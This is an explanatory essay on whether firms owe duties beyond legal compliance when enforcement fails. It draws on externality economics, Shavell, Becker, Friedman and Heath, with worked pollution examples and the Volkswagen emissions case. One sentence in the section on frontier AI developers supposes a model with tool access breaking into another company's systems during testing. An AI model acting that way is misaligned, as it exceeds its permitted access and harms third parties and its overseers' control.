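# Whether firms owe duties beyond legal compliance where enforcement fails

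## What does it mean for a firm to owe more than the law demands?

A beyond-compliance duty is a firm's moral obligation to do more than the law requires. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether firms have such duties. The disagreement matters most where there is an enforcement gap, meaning a harm that the law would have reason to prevent but does not, because legislators have written no rule against it or because nobody enforces the rule. A factory may pollute a river that no inspector visits, or send its smoke across a border into a country whose courts cannot reach it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems raise the same question, but the ideas come from older cases, mostly involving pollution.

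### Externalities and their remedies

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in its price. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the traditional example of a polluter whose smokestack makes life worse for a nearby home owner, raises health care costs and harms businesses such as tourism. When deciding how much to produce, the polluter considers the cost of wages, fuel and machinery but not its neighbours' losses. The private cost of production is therefore lower than the social cost, and the factory produces more goods and smoke than it would if its owner had to pay for those losses too.

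Suppose a filter that stops a factory's smoke would cost the owner $20,000 a year, and the smoke costs each of 1,000 households $50 a year, or $50,000 in all. An owner who looks only at the factory's accounts will not buy the filter. This is a market failure, which means that people trading at market prices have arrived at an inefficient result. The usual standard is Pareto efficiency, a state in which no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The town falls short of this standard because if every household paid the owner $30 a year to run the filter, the owner would come out $10,000 ahead, each household would come out $20 ahead, and nobody would be worse off.

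Curing a market failure can leave some people worse off. If the town simply orders the owner to fit the filter, the owner is $20,000 poorer. Rauterberg, in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, observes that even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off, and that economists therefore developed a looser test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which a change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. The order passes because it saves $50,000 and costs $20,000.

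Economists have four standard remedies for an externality. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. A $50,000 tax on the smoke would make the filter the cheaper choice, and the state would not need to know what filters cost. Regulation is more direct. The government orders the filter, bans a fuel or keeps factories out of residential districts.

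Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards, and is meant to change behaviour beforehand. Shavell (2008) sets out the logic in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the firm pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, so it minimises the same sum and chooses that level of care. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks due. This also leads to the right level of care if the court sets its standard correctly, but it leads to too much of the activity, because a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell adds that the problem extends to any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research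 and development.

The last remedy is a bargain like the $30 deal above. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a rancher whose third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the steer away, and the rancher gives up that money if he adds it. The herd ends up the same size either way. Coase concluded that the harm is reciprocal, a point that people who invoke externalities often skip. Protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, so somebody has to decide which harm is worse.

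All of that assumes bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". A thousand households would have to find one another, agree on shares, draw up a contract and check that the filter was running. Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help in cases like smoke, where many people are involved.

### Where the remedies run out

Each of these remedies depends on somebody being able to see the harm, trace it and make the firm pay. A firm that treats the law purely as a cost will look at the expected penalty, which is the probability of being sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. If the authorities catch the factory one year in ten and the sanction is $50,000, the expected penalty is $5,000 a year, while the filter costs $20,000. The textbook answer, which Shavell gives, is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them, which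 here means raising them to $500,000. But if the factory's entire assets are worth $150,000, it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages for a harm it has caused. The expected penalty then cannot exceed $15,000, so the owner still saves money by not buying the filter.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. A single activity can raise problems on all four. For example, the regulator may know too little to write a good rule, while the victims have little hope of collecting compensation.

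Three conditions recur in arguments that firms have duties in such gaps. One is that enforcement costs too much. In the town, the filter would yield a net gain of $30,000 a year, so an inspectorate that cost $40,000 a year would not be worth having. Coase expected this to be common, and he listed doing nothing among the serious options. Private lawsuits run into the same difficulty. Shavell describes a harm that a firm could prevent for a hundredth of its size, but which is smaller than the cost of suing, so that no victim sues and the firm takes no care. A household that loses $50 a year is in exactly that position. (Note that the filter itself is still a bargain. What the town cannot afford is the policing.)

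Enforcement can also fail when nobody can detect the violation. Shavell mentions pollution whose source is hard to trace. The same problem affects bargains, which Helbling says are unlikely to work when nobody can verify that a polluter has taken the precautions it promised.

The remaining condition is that the harm crosses borders. Helbling's example is greenhouse gases, whose costs fall on the whole world, while few mechanisms exist to compel the people who profit from emitting them. A town council can tax a local factory but not one in another country.

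### The compliance view

Suppose the factory's owner has broken no law. On the compliance view, the owner then has nothing more to answer for. A firm may seek profit by any lawful means, and complaints about harms the law allows belong with legislators. The best-known defence of something like this comes from the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) describes the corporate executive as an employee of the owners, who will generally want as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". The essay ends by stating the limits again, this time as staying within the rules of the game and competing openly and freely, without deception or fraud.

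People who quote Friedman often leave out these limits. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, searched academic websites and found 4,980 hits for the essay's headline about increasing profits, but only 416 for the clause that contains the limits. They are right that the shortened version is a caricature of Friedman's view. But restoring the clause does little for the households under the smoke, because a factory that pollutes openly defrauds nobody, though it would be deceiving people if it published false emissions figures.

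If a community's customs already condemn making one's neighbours ill, Friedman's appeal to "ethical custom" might require the filter. But he never says what ethical custom contains, and his examples suggest that it would not require the filter. He objects, for instance, to an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the company's interests or the law require, because that executive is spending other people's money.

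Friedman tells executives to conform to the law, and he makes no exception for laws that are poorly enforced. An executive who dumps waste illegally because the expected penalty is lower than the disposal bill has broken Friedman's rule as well as the statute. So where the law is clear but unenforced, Friedman and his critics should agree about what the firm ought to do. They disagree about harms that no law covers, or that a law covers so vaguely that a firm can comply with its wording without ending the harm.

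The strict version is famous, but it is unclear how many people hold it. Rauterberg reports that the orthodox view in finance, economics and most of corporate law is that firms should maximise shareholder value within the law. But Brennan, in *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, argues that defenders and critics alike misread stockholder theory as permitting anything legal. On his reading, the theory tells managers to serve stockholders only after meeting whatever obligations they already had, just as a lawyer may not dump toxins in the ocean to keep a client out of jail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* also reads the theory as a view about the goal of management that leaves open what moral constraints apply. Brennan objects that this makes the theory empty, because it does not specify the prior obligations. Joseph Heath tries to specify them with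 his market failures approach, which holds that firms must not profit from the market failures that justify regulation.

### Profitable, admirable, owed

People who urge firms to do more than the law requires often treat three different claims as one: that doing more is profitable, that it is admirable, and that the firm owes it.

Whether care is profitable is a factual question, and there is some evidence that it is. Elrick and Thies cite a review of twenty-one studies comparing firms' social responsibility with their financial performance, of which twelve found a positive relation and only one a negative relation. But profitable firms may simply have more to spend on good works, so the direction of cause is open. Even if care is profitable on average, that gives the factory's owner no reason to buy a filter that loses money. Elrick and Thies also cite a finding that treating a firm's stakeholders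 well raised shareholder wealth while participating in social issues did not, which is roughly what one would expect if employees and customers can reward a firm and strangers downwind cannot. Friedman thought that much talk of social responsibility was a "cloak" for spending that a company would have chosen anyway, such as improving the small town where it recruits its workers. He did not object to such spending, and it doesn't need a theory of duty to justify it either.

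Admirable conduct goes beyond what anyone could insist on. Friedman allows that a proprietor who accepts a lower return to serve a social purpose is spending his own money and has every right to. The town should be grateful if the factory's owner pays for a public park, but nobody has a grievance if she does not.

The claim that she owes the households a filter is stronger. It means that she wrongs them by leaving the smoke as it is, that they may fairly blame her, and that the expense alone does not excuse her. The question of whether firms have duties beyond compliance is only about this stronger claim. A firm's record of profitable or generous acts does not settle that question.

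Nor does the state of the law. A legal duty exists because a legislature, an agency or a court has imposed it, and lawyers can look it up. A moral duty may exist without any of that, and a breach of it may carry no sanction except blame. The two overlap a great deal, since most people think they have some moral duty to obey reasonable laws, but someone who shows that the factory has acted lawfully has not yet shown that it has acted rightly. (The reverse holds too. A good moral argument for the filter gives the households nothing to take to court.)

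Writers also disagree about whether a firm itself can bear a duty. Friedman says that "only people can have responsibilities". Philosophers have disputed this since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate from Peter French, who argued that firms act intentionally through their internal decision structures and so are responsible for what they do, to Manuel Velasquez, who replied that a firm's members bring about those acts and so bear the responsibility. Christian List and Philip Pettit later argued that a group's decision can differ from the decisions of its members, which would make the group an agent in its own right. John Hasnas thinks the answer matters little, because a society can regulate firms and make them pay restitution whether or not they are moral agents.

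For most purposes, "the firm owes a filter" can mean that the people with authority over the factory ought to make sure it has one. But managers may lack the authority to spend the money, and shareholders, who bear much of the cost, may never have had a say in the decision. A duty on the firm does not automatically become a personal obligation of every shareholder.

### Training, internal deployment and release

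A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its work has three relevant stages. In training, the company adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, using vast amounts of data and then practice on tasks, until the model can write, program or carry out long assignments on a computer. In internal deployment, the developer uses its own model for research or testing, before or without public release. In release, the developer gives others access, either through a service it controls and can switch off or by publishing the weights, which others can then copy and run outside the developer's control.

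The harms in question are those that people outside these transactions might suffer. A criminal might use a released model to attack a hospital's network or to help make a biological weapon. A model with access to computer tools might break into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it. Someone might steal the weights of a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release.

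A subscriber who gets bad advice from a model is also harmed, but the economics are different. Shavell notes that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller some reason to make it safer. The hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case it can't put pressure on the developer by paying less or cancelling a subscription.

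## How does the case for regulation become a duty on the firm?

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers an argument for the filter that Friedman's followers should find hard to dismiss, because it begins with their own reason for letting firms seek profit. It has four steps:

1. Firms may seek profit, even at their rivals' expense, because competition for profit leads markets towards efficient results.
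2. An externality breaks the link between profit and efficiency. A firm can then earn more by making society worse off, and the reason for letting it seek profit does not cover those earnings.
3. This is why a government may regulate the activity that causes the externality.
4. The same reason applies to the firm when the regulation is missing or nobody enforces it. The firm should therefore give up the profit that a good regulation would have denied it.

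The opening step relies on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under which the outcome is Pareto efficient if firms maximise profit and consumers pursue their own preferences in perfectly competitive markets. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, list some of the conditions: a market for everything, no cost to making a deal, no firm with power over prices, and no externalities of the kind a polluting smokestack creates.

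Suppose the factory makes crates. The last crate of the day uses $9 of wood and labour, and a buyer pays $10 for it. In a competitive market, the wood and labour were worth roughly $9 to other users, so the owner's $1 profit is also a gain to society. Now suppose that making the crate also does $3 of smoke damage to the neighbours. The owner still earns $1, but society is $2 worse off than if nobody had made the crate, so the profit is no longer evidence that the factory is doing something useful.

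### How the argument developed

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who helped to prove the theorem, also wrote about what follows when its conditions fail. His *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency* (1973) identified two situations in which maximising profit is inefficient: when a firm does not pay for costs it causes, as with pollution, and when a seller knows far more than the buyer about a product. Arrow considered regulation, taxes and legal liability as remedies, and then added ethical codes. The Spanish-language essay *La responsabilidad de las firmas* presents him as arguing that a firm's responsibility extends beyond competing and obeying the law. In *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, Cato and Lutz (2018) find that Arrow treated moral obligations and social norms throughout his work as very important for overcoming market failures.

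Arrow, though, was mainly interested in what would make an economy work better. A summary of one of his later lectures, in CUHK's *Professor Kenneth J. Arrow*, gives the first three steps in order: competitive markets are efficient, so governments should intervene when people impose costs on one another outside the market, as polluters do. Someone can accept all of that, and agree that a code of ethics would usefully supplement the tax system, without thinking that the factory's owner wrongs anybody.

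In *Morality and the Invisible Hand* (1981), Christopher McMahon proposed that the conditions for an efficient market could also serve as moral requirements on the people who trade in it. He called these requirements the implicit morality of the market. If the theorem that competitive markets are efficient assumes that nobody dumps costs on outsiders, then a trader who uses it to defend profit-seeking has already accepted a rule against dumping them.

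Heath turned this idea into a theory of business ethics, first in articles such as *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006) and then in his 2014 collection, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*. He had to explain why the rules for business should differ from those of ordinary life at all. His answer is that markets are contests, like football. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews passes on Heath's example of a player about to kick the winning field goal, whom nobody wants to stop and ask how he would like it if the other team did that to him. In the same way, a petrol station should be free to undercut the station across the street. But a contest has a purpose, and Heath thinks that firms should play in a way that serves it. His book turns the conditions for efficiency into a list of imperatives, which includes these:

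- minimise negative externalities
- reduce information asymmetries
- do not exploit the diffusion of ownership (the fact that thousands of scattered shareholders cannot keep watch on managers)
- avoid erecting barriers to entry
- do not oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections
- do not seek tariffs or other protection
- do not behave opportunistically.

Much of this would appear on any business ethicist's list, but Heath's reason for it is unusual. He objects to profiting from a market failure because doing so undermines the social benefits that were supposed to justify profit-seeking. As the same reviewer notes, he does not appeal to rights, fairness or the greatest happiness.

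Heath also explains why the law will always leave some of this work undone. According to Endörfer and Larue, he calls the law a blunt instrument and says that the state often lacks the information to write a good rule, and that administering a rule can cost more than the rule would gain. The town in the smoke example has that last problem, but if an owner fits the filter unasked, the town gets the benefit without anyone paying for inspectors. So the cost of enforcing a rule does not remove the owner's duty, though other reasons for not having a rule might.

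Wayne Norman's *Business Ethics as Self-Regulation* (2011) mainly contributes a method. It suggests justifying a firm's duties beyond the law with the same concepts that regulators use to justify the law itself. Norman points out that most business ethicists agree that a good firm does more than the law requires, but defend the extra duties with quite different concepts. An economist who defends a pollution rule talks about externalities and compliance costs, while an ethicist who wants a firm to go beyond the rule talks about stakeholders or corporate citizenship. Norman thought the ethicists' frameworks were too vague, and in particular that they could not separate what a firm owes from what it would merely be kind to do. The regulator's concepts can at least begin to separate the two. They suggest that a factory owes other people a filter, which prevents damage it would do to them, but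 not a public park, which corrects nothing it has done.

### A slogan that says too much

Endörfer and Larue sum up the common core of Heath's imperatives as "Do not exploit market failures." Taken literally, this rules out a good deal of innocent behaviour, because a business can profit from a market failure without making anyone worse off. A shop selling air purifiers in the town gets most of its customers because of the smoke, which is an externality. An orchard next door to a beekeeper benefits from a positive externality, since the bees pollinate its blossom for free.

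Heath seems to have seen the difficulty, since Endörfer and Larue quote him using the softer phrase "almost always bad" in 2019. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related worry that if anything short of efficiency is unethical, then a firm acts wrongly when its activities happen to benefit strangers for free, which is implausible.

The smoke example suggests a narrower rule. A firm should not gain by imposing on others a cost that an efficient market would have made it bear, and it should not work to keep such a market failure going. The purifier shop follows this rule as long as it only sells purifiers. If it paid a lobbyist to fight the filter law, it would break Heath's imperative against opposing corrective regulation.

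### From a justified law to a duty

*Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein 2016) summarizes the approach, very roughly, as the idea that managers should behave as if they were complying with an ideal set of regulations. This summary is convenient but false as a general principle. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Even if the law requiring the switch was already justified in 1966, a driver who acted as if it existed that year would have risked killing somebody.

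The trouble with the Swedish driver is that keeping right does no good until everyone else does it too. The filter is different, because it clears the town's air whether or not any other factory in the country has one. So the step from "a law would be justified" to "the firm must act as if it existed" works only when the conduct that the law would require does its good without the law. (Competition complicates this, since a filter that drives the factory out of business may achieve little if a dirtier rival takes over its customers.)

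The argument has a second gap. Even if efficiency is the reason for letting firms seek profit, and that reason no longer applies when the profit comes from smoke, it doesn't follow that the profit is wrong. Collecting stamps does nothing for the efficiency of the economy, and nobody thinks it needs an excuse. An activity needs a justification only if there is something to be said against it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that imposing uncompensated costs on other people is wrong unless something justifies it.

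Heath appears to accept that premise. Endörfer and Larue quote his reply to the complaint that competition hurts the losers: the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the wrongness of the harm. If the wrongness of a harm has to be outweighed, the harm was wrong to begin with. On this reading, the market suspends part of ordinary morality for the sake of the benefits of competition, and the suspension ends where there are no such benefits. The owner is then bound by the same rule as everyone else, not to make the neighbours ill in order to save money. I think this is the best version of the argument, but it relies on the everyday morality that Heath had hoped to do without.

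Heath also grounds the duty by comparing managers to professionals, whose role comes with obligations. He argues that people whose role depends on the competitive market must not undermine it. Von Kriegstein finds this inadequate. Endörfer and Larue see no reason to limit the duty to managers, since markets would still be inefficient if managers behaved perfectly and everyone else exploited every market failure they could find. If the duty comes from the ordinary rule against harming people, it does not depend on anyone's professional role, although who inside the firm must act on it remains unsettled.

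Endörfer and Larue's main objection to the step is that firms do not know enough to take it. They imagine a firm that dumps toxic by-products into a river, upstream of its own customers. The efficient amount of dumping may not be zero, because the customers might accept some pollution if it made the product cheap enough. To find that amount, the firm would have to know exactly how its customers weigh clean water against low prices. Prices in a working market would reveal this, but there is no market in clean water here, so the firm is supposed to act on information that only the missing market could supply.

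This is a good objection to the claim that firms must bring about the efficient outcome, but a weaker one to the claim that they must avoid gross departures from it. The factory owner does not need to know the households' exact losses. The filter is worth its cost as long as the smoke does more than $20 of damage per household, so the $50 estimate could be more than double the true figure without changing the verdict. Where the filter's cost and the damage are close, the owner may not know what to do, but a regulator probably would not know either.

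In one passage, Heath retreats to a more modest standard. Actual markets never reach the ideal, he says, but every voluntary exchange makes both parties better off, and these small gains are what markets are good for. Endörfer and Larue reply that this standard is too weak. A monopolist who overcharges still leaves each customer better off than without the product, so if mutual benefit is all that matters, it is hard to say why exploiting a monopoly is wrong. The standard also wouldn't protect the households, because the owner and the buyer both gain from the last crate while the households breathe the smoke.

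Endörfer and Larue also make a broader objection. Heath's imperatives get their authority from the efficient outcome, and they argue that the imperatives lose this authority if the outcome is out of reach even when everyone obeys. A related idea in economics, the theory of the second best, says that correcting one market failure among many can make matters worse. That sometimes happens, but the objection as Endörfer and Larue state it is too broad. The filter saves the town $30,000 a year even if half the other markets in the country are failing, and it would be strange to tell the households that they have no complaint about the smoke because the steel industry is a cartel.

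A last difficulty is that firms may not listen. Endörfer and Larue distinguish market failures that arise because firms know the rules and ignore them, because they lack information, or because they have never thought about the rules. They say moral argument helps only in the last case, and that it is odd to appeal to the conscience of a firm whose lack of conscience caused the problem. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise asks why a company would care about efficiency when it could make more money within the law. These are reasons to expect little from the duty, but not to doubt that it exists, since plenty of people ignore duties they plainly have.

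### Efficient outcomes that do serious harm

In their other objection to Heath, Endörfer and Larue grant him that every market is perfectly competitive, so that there are no failures to exploit. Suppose Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion and their price collapses. Bob does well, but Ann, who has no savings and no other income, starves.

Economists call Ann's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning that it reaches her through a change in prices. The smoke is a non-pecuniary externality, because it reaches the households directly. Pecuniary externalities do not make a market inefficient. The outcome was Pareto efficient before the change and still is, since the only way to help Ann is to take something from Bob. A theory that requires firms only to respect efficiency therefore gives no reason to object to Ann's starvation.

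Heath's general answer, as already mentioned, is that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to its losers. Endörfer and Larue respond that in their example no benefit outweighs the harm, because the market has only moved from one efficient outcome to another. This seems to dismiss Heath's answer too quickly. They get the result by stipulating that consumers gain nothing from the change, whereas Heath is defending a system in which growers learn from prices what people want to eat. That system might be worth having even if some price changes within it do no good.

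A better answer, which Heath also gives, is that the state can redistribute. The second theorem of welfare economics shows that a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution if the starting assets are right, so a tax on Bob could keep Ann alive without damaging the market. Endörfer and Larue accept this but point out that it weakens Heath's reason for recommending efficiency. He had considered efficiency uncontroversial because it involved changes from which everyone gains, but Bob may lose more in tax than he gained from the market.

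I think they are right that efficiency cannot be the whole of business ethics, or even of Heath's own theory. But the objection does less damage to the duty to install the filter. Efficiency requires too little in Ann's case, but that is no reason to think it requires too much when it requires the factory's owner to stop the smoke. It is also unclear what Bob should have done differently, since he grew apples that people wanted, and the natural remedy for Ann is a welfare state.

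### Other foundations for the duty

Endörfer and Larue keep Heath's approach but change its foundation. Like Heath, they are contractualists, who think an act is permissible if one could justify it to everyone it affects. Heath tries to meet that standard by pointing to efficient outcomes. They would have firms meet it more directly, by trading only where both sides expect to gain, not discriminating, and not exploiting market failures that foreseeably do serious harm. In their view, a negative externality is wrong because it makes third parties worse off without their consent or compensation.

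Arthur Applbaum had already made a similar argument about adversarial professions. According to Norman's article on business ethics in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2013), Applbaum argues that a deliberately competitive institution may permit conduct that ordinary morality forbids, but only if the people it harms could not reasonably reject the institution.

The change of foundation affects what a firm must do in practice. Endörfer and Larue's version does not require a firm to eliminate every externality. They think workers might accept mild air pollution from a steel mill that offers them good jobs, whether or not that level of pollution is efficient. But the distribution of the harm matters a great deal. Suppose that the $50,000 of smoke damage does not fall evenly on 1,000 households, and that 990 of them notice nothing while ten, each with an asthmatic child, lose $5,000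 apiece. The total is the same, so an efficiency calculation gives the same answer, but the smoke is much harder to justify to those ten families than it would be to households losing $50 each.

One can also argue for the duty without mentioning markets. People have a right not to have others damage their health or property without their consent. The smoke does that, and the legislature's silence does not count as the households' consent. This argument is shorter than Heath's and doesn't depend on economics. But taken strictly, it forbids nearly everything. Driving to work puts strangers at some risk, and Bob harmed Ann by selling fruit. Anyone who defends a rule against harm has to say which harms count and how much precaution is enough, and then the regulator's comparison of the damage with the cost of preventing it starts to look useful again.

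When a harm is serious, falls on people who never agreed to it, and would cost less to prevent than it does in damage, Heath and the defender of rights agree that the firm must prevent it. They part over harms that are efficient but uncompensated. Suppose the filter costs $80,000 a year instead of $20,000. Preventing $50,000 of damage at that price would be wasteful, so efficiency recommends leaving the filter in the shop. It still requires the owner to take the damage into account, perhaps by making fewer crates, but it doesn't require her to give the households a cent. Someone who believes that the households have a right to clean air will say that she owes them either the filter or $50 each. (She should prefer to pay, since compensation would cost her $30,000 less than the filter.)

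The choice between strict liability and negligence also depends on whether victims have a claim to compensation. Either rule will do if the only aim is to get firms to take the right amount of care. But if victims do have such a claim, negligence falls short, because a firm that has taken every precaution worth taking may still owe them money that the rule doesn't require it to pay.

Conversely, a manufacturer that lobbies for a tariff, or spends heavily to keep a newcomer out of its market, may make the economy less efficient without violating anyone's rights. Heath condemns both practices. A defender of rights might object to neither, and only to the factory that poisons ten families because filters are expensive.

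## Which failures of enforcement leave a duty standing?

Economists have a standard account of when a firm with no conscience will still take precautions. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumed that a person breaks a rule when he expects to gain more by doing so than by using his time and money in other ways. In his account, offenders differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. He used "crime" broadly enough to cover tax evasion and traffic violations, so the account also fits a firm deciding whether to obey a safety rule.

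Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives Becker's formula. If an offence is worth *Y*, and the offender runs a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, his expected utility is *pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y)*. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this simplifies to *Y − pF*. When the offence consists of leaving out a precaution, *Y* is the money saved, which is the precaution's cost, *C*. The firm therefore gains *C − pF* by leaving it out, and takes the precaution only if

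*C ≤ pF*

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Harm to outsiders does not appear in the condition, so it affects the firm's decision only if someone attaches a penalty to it.

### A rule that is not worth having

Suppose a chemical company stores a toxic gas near a town. A backup containment system would cost $4 million a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost the townspeople $1 billion. On average, it would prevent $10 million of losses a year. The law requires the system, but inspectors catch only one omission in ten, and the fine is $20 million. The expected penalty of $2 million is less than the cost of the system, so the company doesn't install it.

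The state could double either the fine or the chance of catching the company. That would bring the expected penalty up to $4 million, and anything beyond that would make the system the cheaper choice. But suppose that policing the rule properly would cost $7 million a year in inspectors, tests and court time. The yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are then as follows:

| | Expected loss to outsiders | Precaution | Policing | Total |
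|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no precaution | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Enforced rule | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Precaution without policing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A legislature that can choose only between the first two rows should choose the first, because an enforced rule would cost $11 million to save $10 million. But the company can choose the third row, which leaves society $6 million better off than doing nothing. As with the factory's filter, the legislature's reason for not enforcing the rule doesn't justify the company in leaving out the system.

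In general, suppose a precaution costs *C* to take and *M* to police, and prevents expected harm *B*. The precaution is worth taking if *B* is greater than *C*, but a rule requiring it is worth having only if *B* is greater than *C + M*. When *B* lies between *C* and *C + M*, as 10 lies between 4 and 11, firms still have a duty to take the precaution even though no law requires it.

This creates another problem for the idea that a firm should act as if ideal regulations were in force. Von Kriegstein concedes that whether a law should exist depends partly on its cost. The law in the example should not exist, because it would waste $1 million a year. Under a literal reading of the idea, the company would therefore have no duty in the case where its duty seems clearest. A better test is whether the rule would be justified if enforcing it cost nothing.

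Becker was working out how much a state should spend on enforcement. As Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, he concluded that there is an optimal amount of crime because fighting crime is costly. A company might argue that its missing containment system is part of that optimum. But Becker measured the net damage of an offence as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender, so even after crediting the company with its savings, its choice costs society 10 − 4 = $6 million a year. The state tolerates that loss only because removing it would cost $7 million.

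(Stigler doubted that offenders' gains should count at all, and asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone takes in murder or arson. Counting them seems fair in this case, since the $4 million would pay for steel and labour that other people could use.)

Stigler also raises a difficulty for the idea that policing can cost too much. Raising a fine often takes no extra resources, so the state could seemingly save on inspectors everywhere by catching fewer omissions and imposing larger fines. If it could cheaply catch one omission in a hundred, a fine of $400 million would produce the same $4 million expected penalty.

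He answers that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Likewise, a company that already faces ruin for a missing backup system has little more to fear from venting the gas on purpose. Courts also make mistakes, and a $400 million fine could destroy an innocent company. The state also can't collect more than the company owns. So some rules are too expensive to enforce, though fewer than the cost of inspections alone would suggest.

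Officials may leave a rule unenforced without having done this arithmetic. Stigler cites the US Federal Trade Commission's report on its policing of fur and textile labels in fiscal year 1966. The agency spent $1,272,000, or about $100 a plant, plus overhead to inspect 12,625 plants and settle 213 cases. Stigler complained that it had no criterion for deciding whether that was too much enforcement or too little.

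### Lawsuits and conscience

The townspeople might not need inspectors if they could sue after a leak. One of Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation favours liability here, because the company knows its own plant better than a regulator. But the company may be unable to pay damages in full. Suppose it owns assets worth $300 million and the townspeople would certainly sue. Its expected liability is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year, which is still less than the system costs.

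But the expected fine adds $2 million, for a total of $5 million, so the company installs the system. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds more generally that neither regulation nor liability reduces risk adequately on its own, so a society usually does better with both. Even the combination can fail, though. If the townspeople had only an even chance of bringing a successful suit, the two expected payments would total $3.5 million, and the company would again choose not to install the system.

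Morality can partly make up for missing enforcement. In *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, Shavell (2001) compares the two as ways of influencing behaviour, looking at their social costs and the size and likelihood of their sanctions. Law relies on the threat of sanctions, while morality relies on guilt and disapproval for bad acts and on feelings of virtue and praise for good ones.

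Guilt is more likely than a legal penalty, because whoever decides to leave out the containment system knows about it even if no inspector comes. If *g* were the amount of money the decision-maker would give up to avoid that guilt, the condition would become *C ≤ pF + g*, and a *g* of $2 million would be enough. But companies do not feel guilt, and a dozen managers who each approved part of the decision may feel very little, so their discomfort is unlikely to outweigh a saving of millions.

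Kaplow and Shavell (2007) built a model in which guilt and virtue take resources to instil, and found that a society should use them chiefly to control externalities. Guilt works best when it can deter most harmful acts, and virtue when only a few people can be persuaded to behave well. So if only a handful of small polluters will ever clean up, it may be better to praise them than to shame the rest. This is advice about which feelings to cultivate, and it leaves open what anyone owes. Polluters who will never reform may still have done wrong, even if shaming them is pointless.

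### Too many polluters to police

A duty that survives a lack of enforcement in an invented example should also survive it in real cases, and the reason enforcement is missing matters. The clearest reason is the cost of policing. When the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced its hazardous waste rules in 1980, it exempted most businesses that produced less than 1,000 kilograms a month. These hundreds of thousands of businesses, mainly places like garages, print shops and dry cleaners, produced only about 1% of the country's hazardous waste, and the agency said it lacked the resources to oversee them all. Congress cut the threshold to 100 kilograms in 1984.

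The exemption allowed a garage to send solvent to an ordinary landfill. Suppose that specialist disposal of one drum costs $200 more than the landfill, and that the drum would do $1,000 of expected damage to the wells nearby. The amounts are much smaller than the chemical company's, but the precaution again costs less than the damage it would prevent. Proper disposal is therefore worth the money, even though an inspector for every garage might not be. The garage is not excused by adding almost nothing to the national total, since its precaution also costs very little.

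Officials sometimes call a rule too costly when they mean that complying with it would cost too much. As with the $80,000 filter, efficiency would not require the garage to spend $2,000 to prevent $1,000 of damage. If a rule "failed a cost-benefit test", one therefore cannot tell whether the duty stands without knowing whether the precaution or the enforcement was too expensive.

### Harms that inspectors cannot see

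When a harm is hard to detect, *p* is low, but *B* and *C* are unchanged. If anything, the duty is clearer, because the firm may be the only party able to prevent the harm.

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On American roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Regulators, who tested cars in laboratories, missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured the cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments and published their results in 2014. In 2015, the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

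Volkswagen broke the law and deceived people, which even Milton Friedman's rules forbid, so we don't need a theory of beyond-compliance duties to condemn it. The case also shows that a firm can influence *p*. It can spend money on hiding the omission instead of on the precaution, and hiding may be cheaper. A firm that has hidden its omission can hardly use the lack of enforcement as an excuse.

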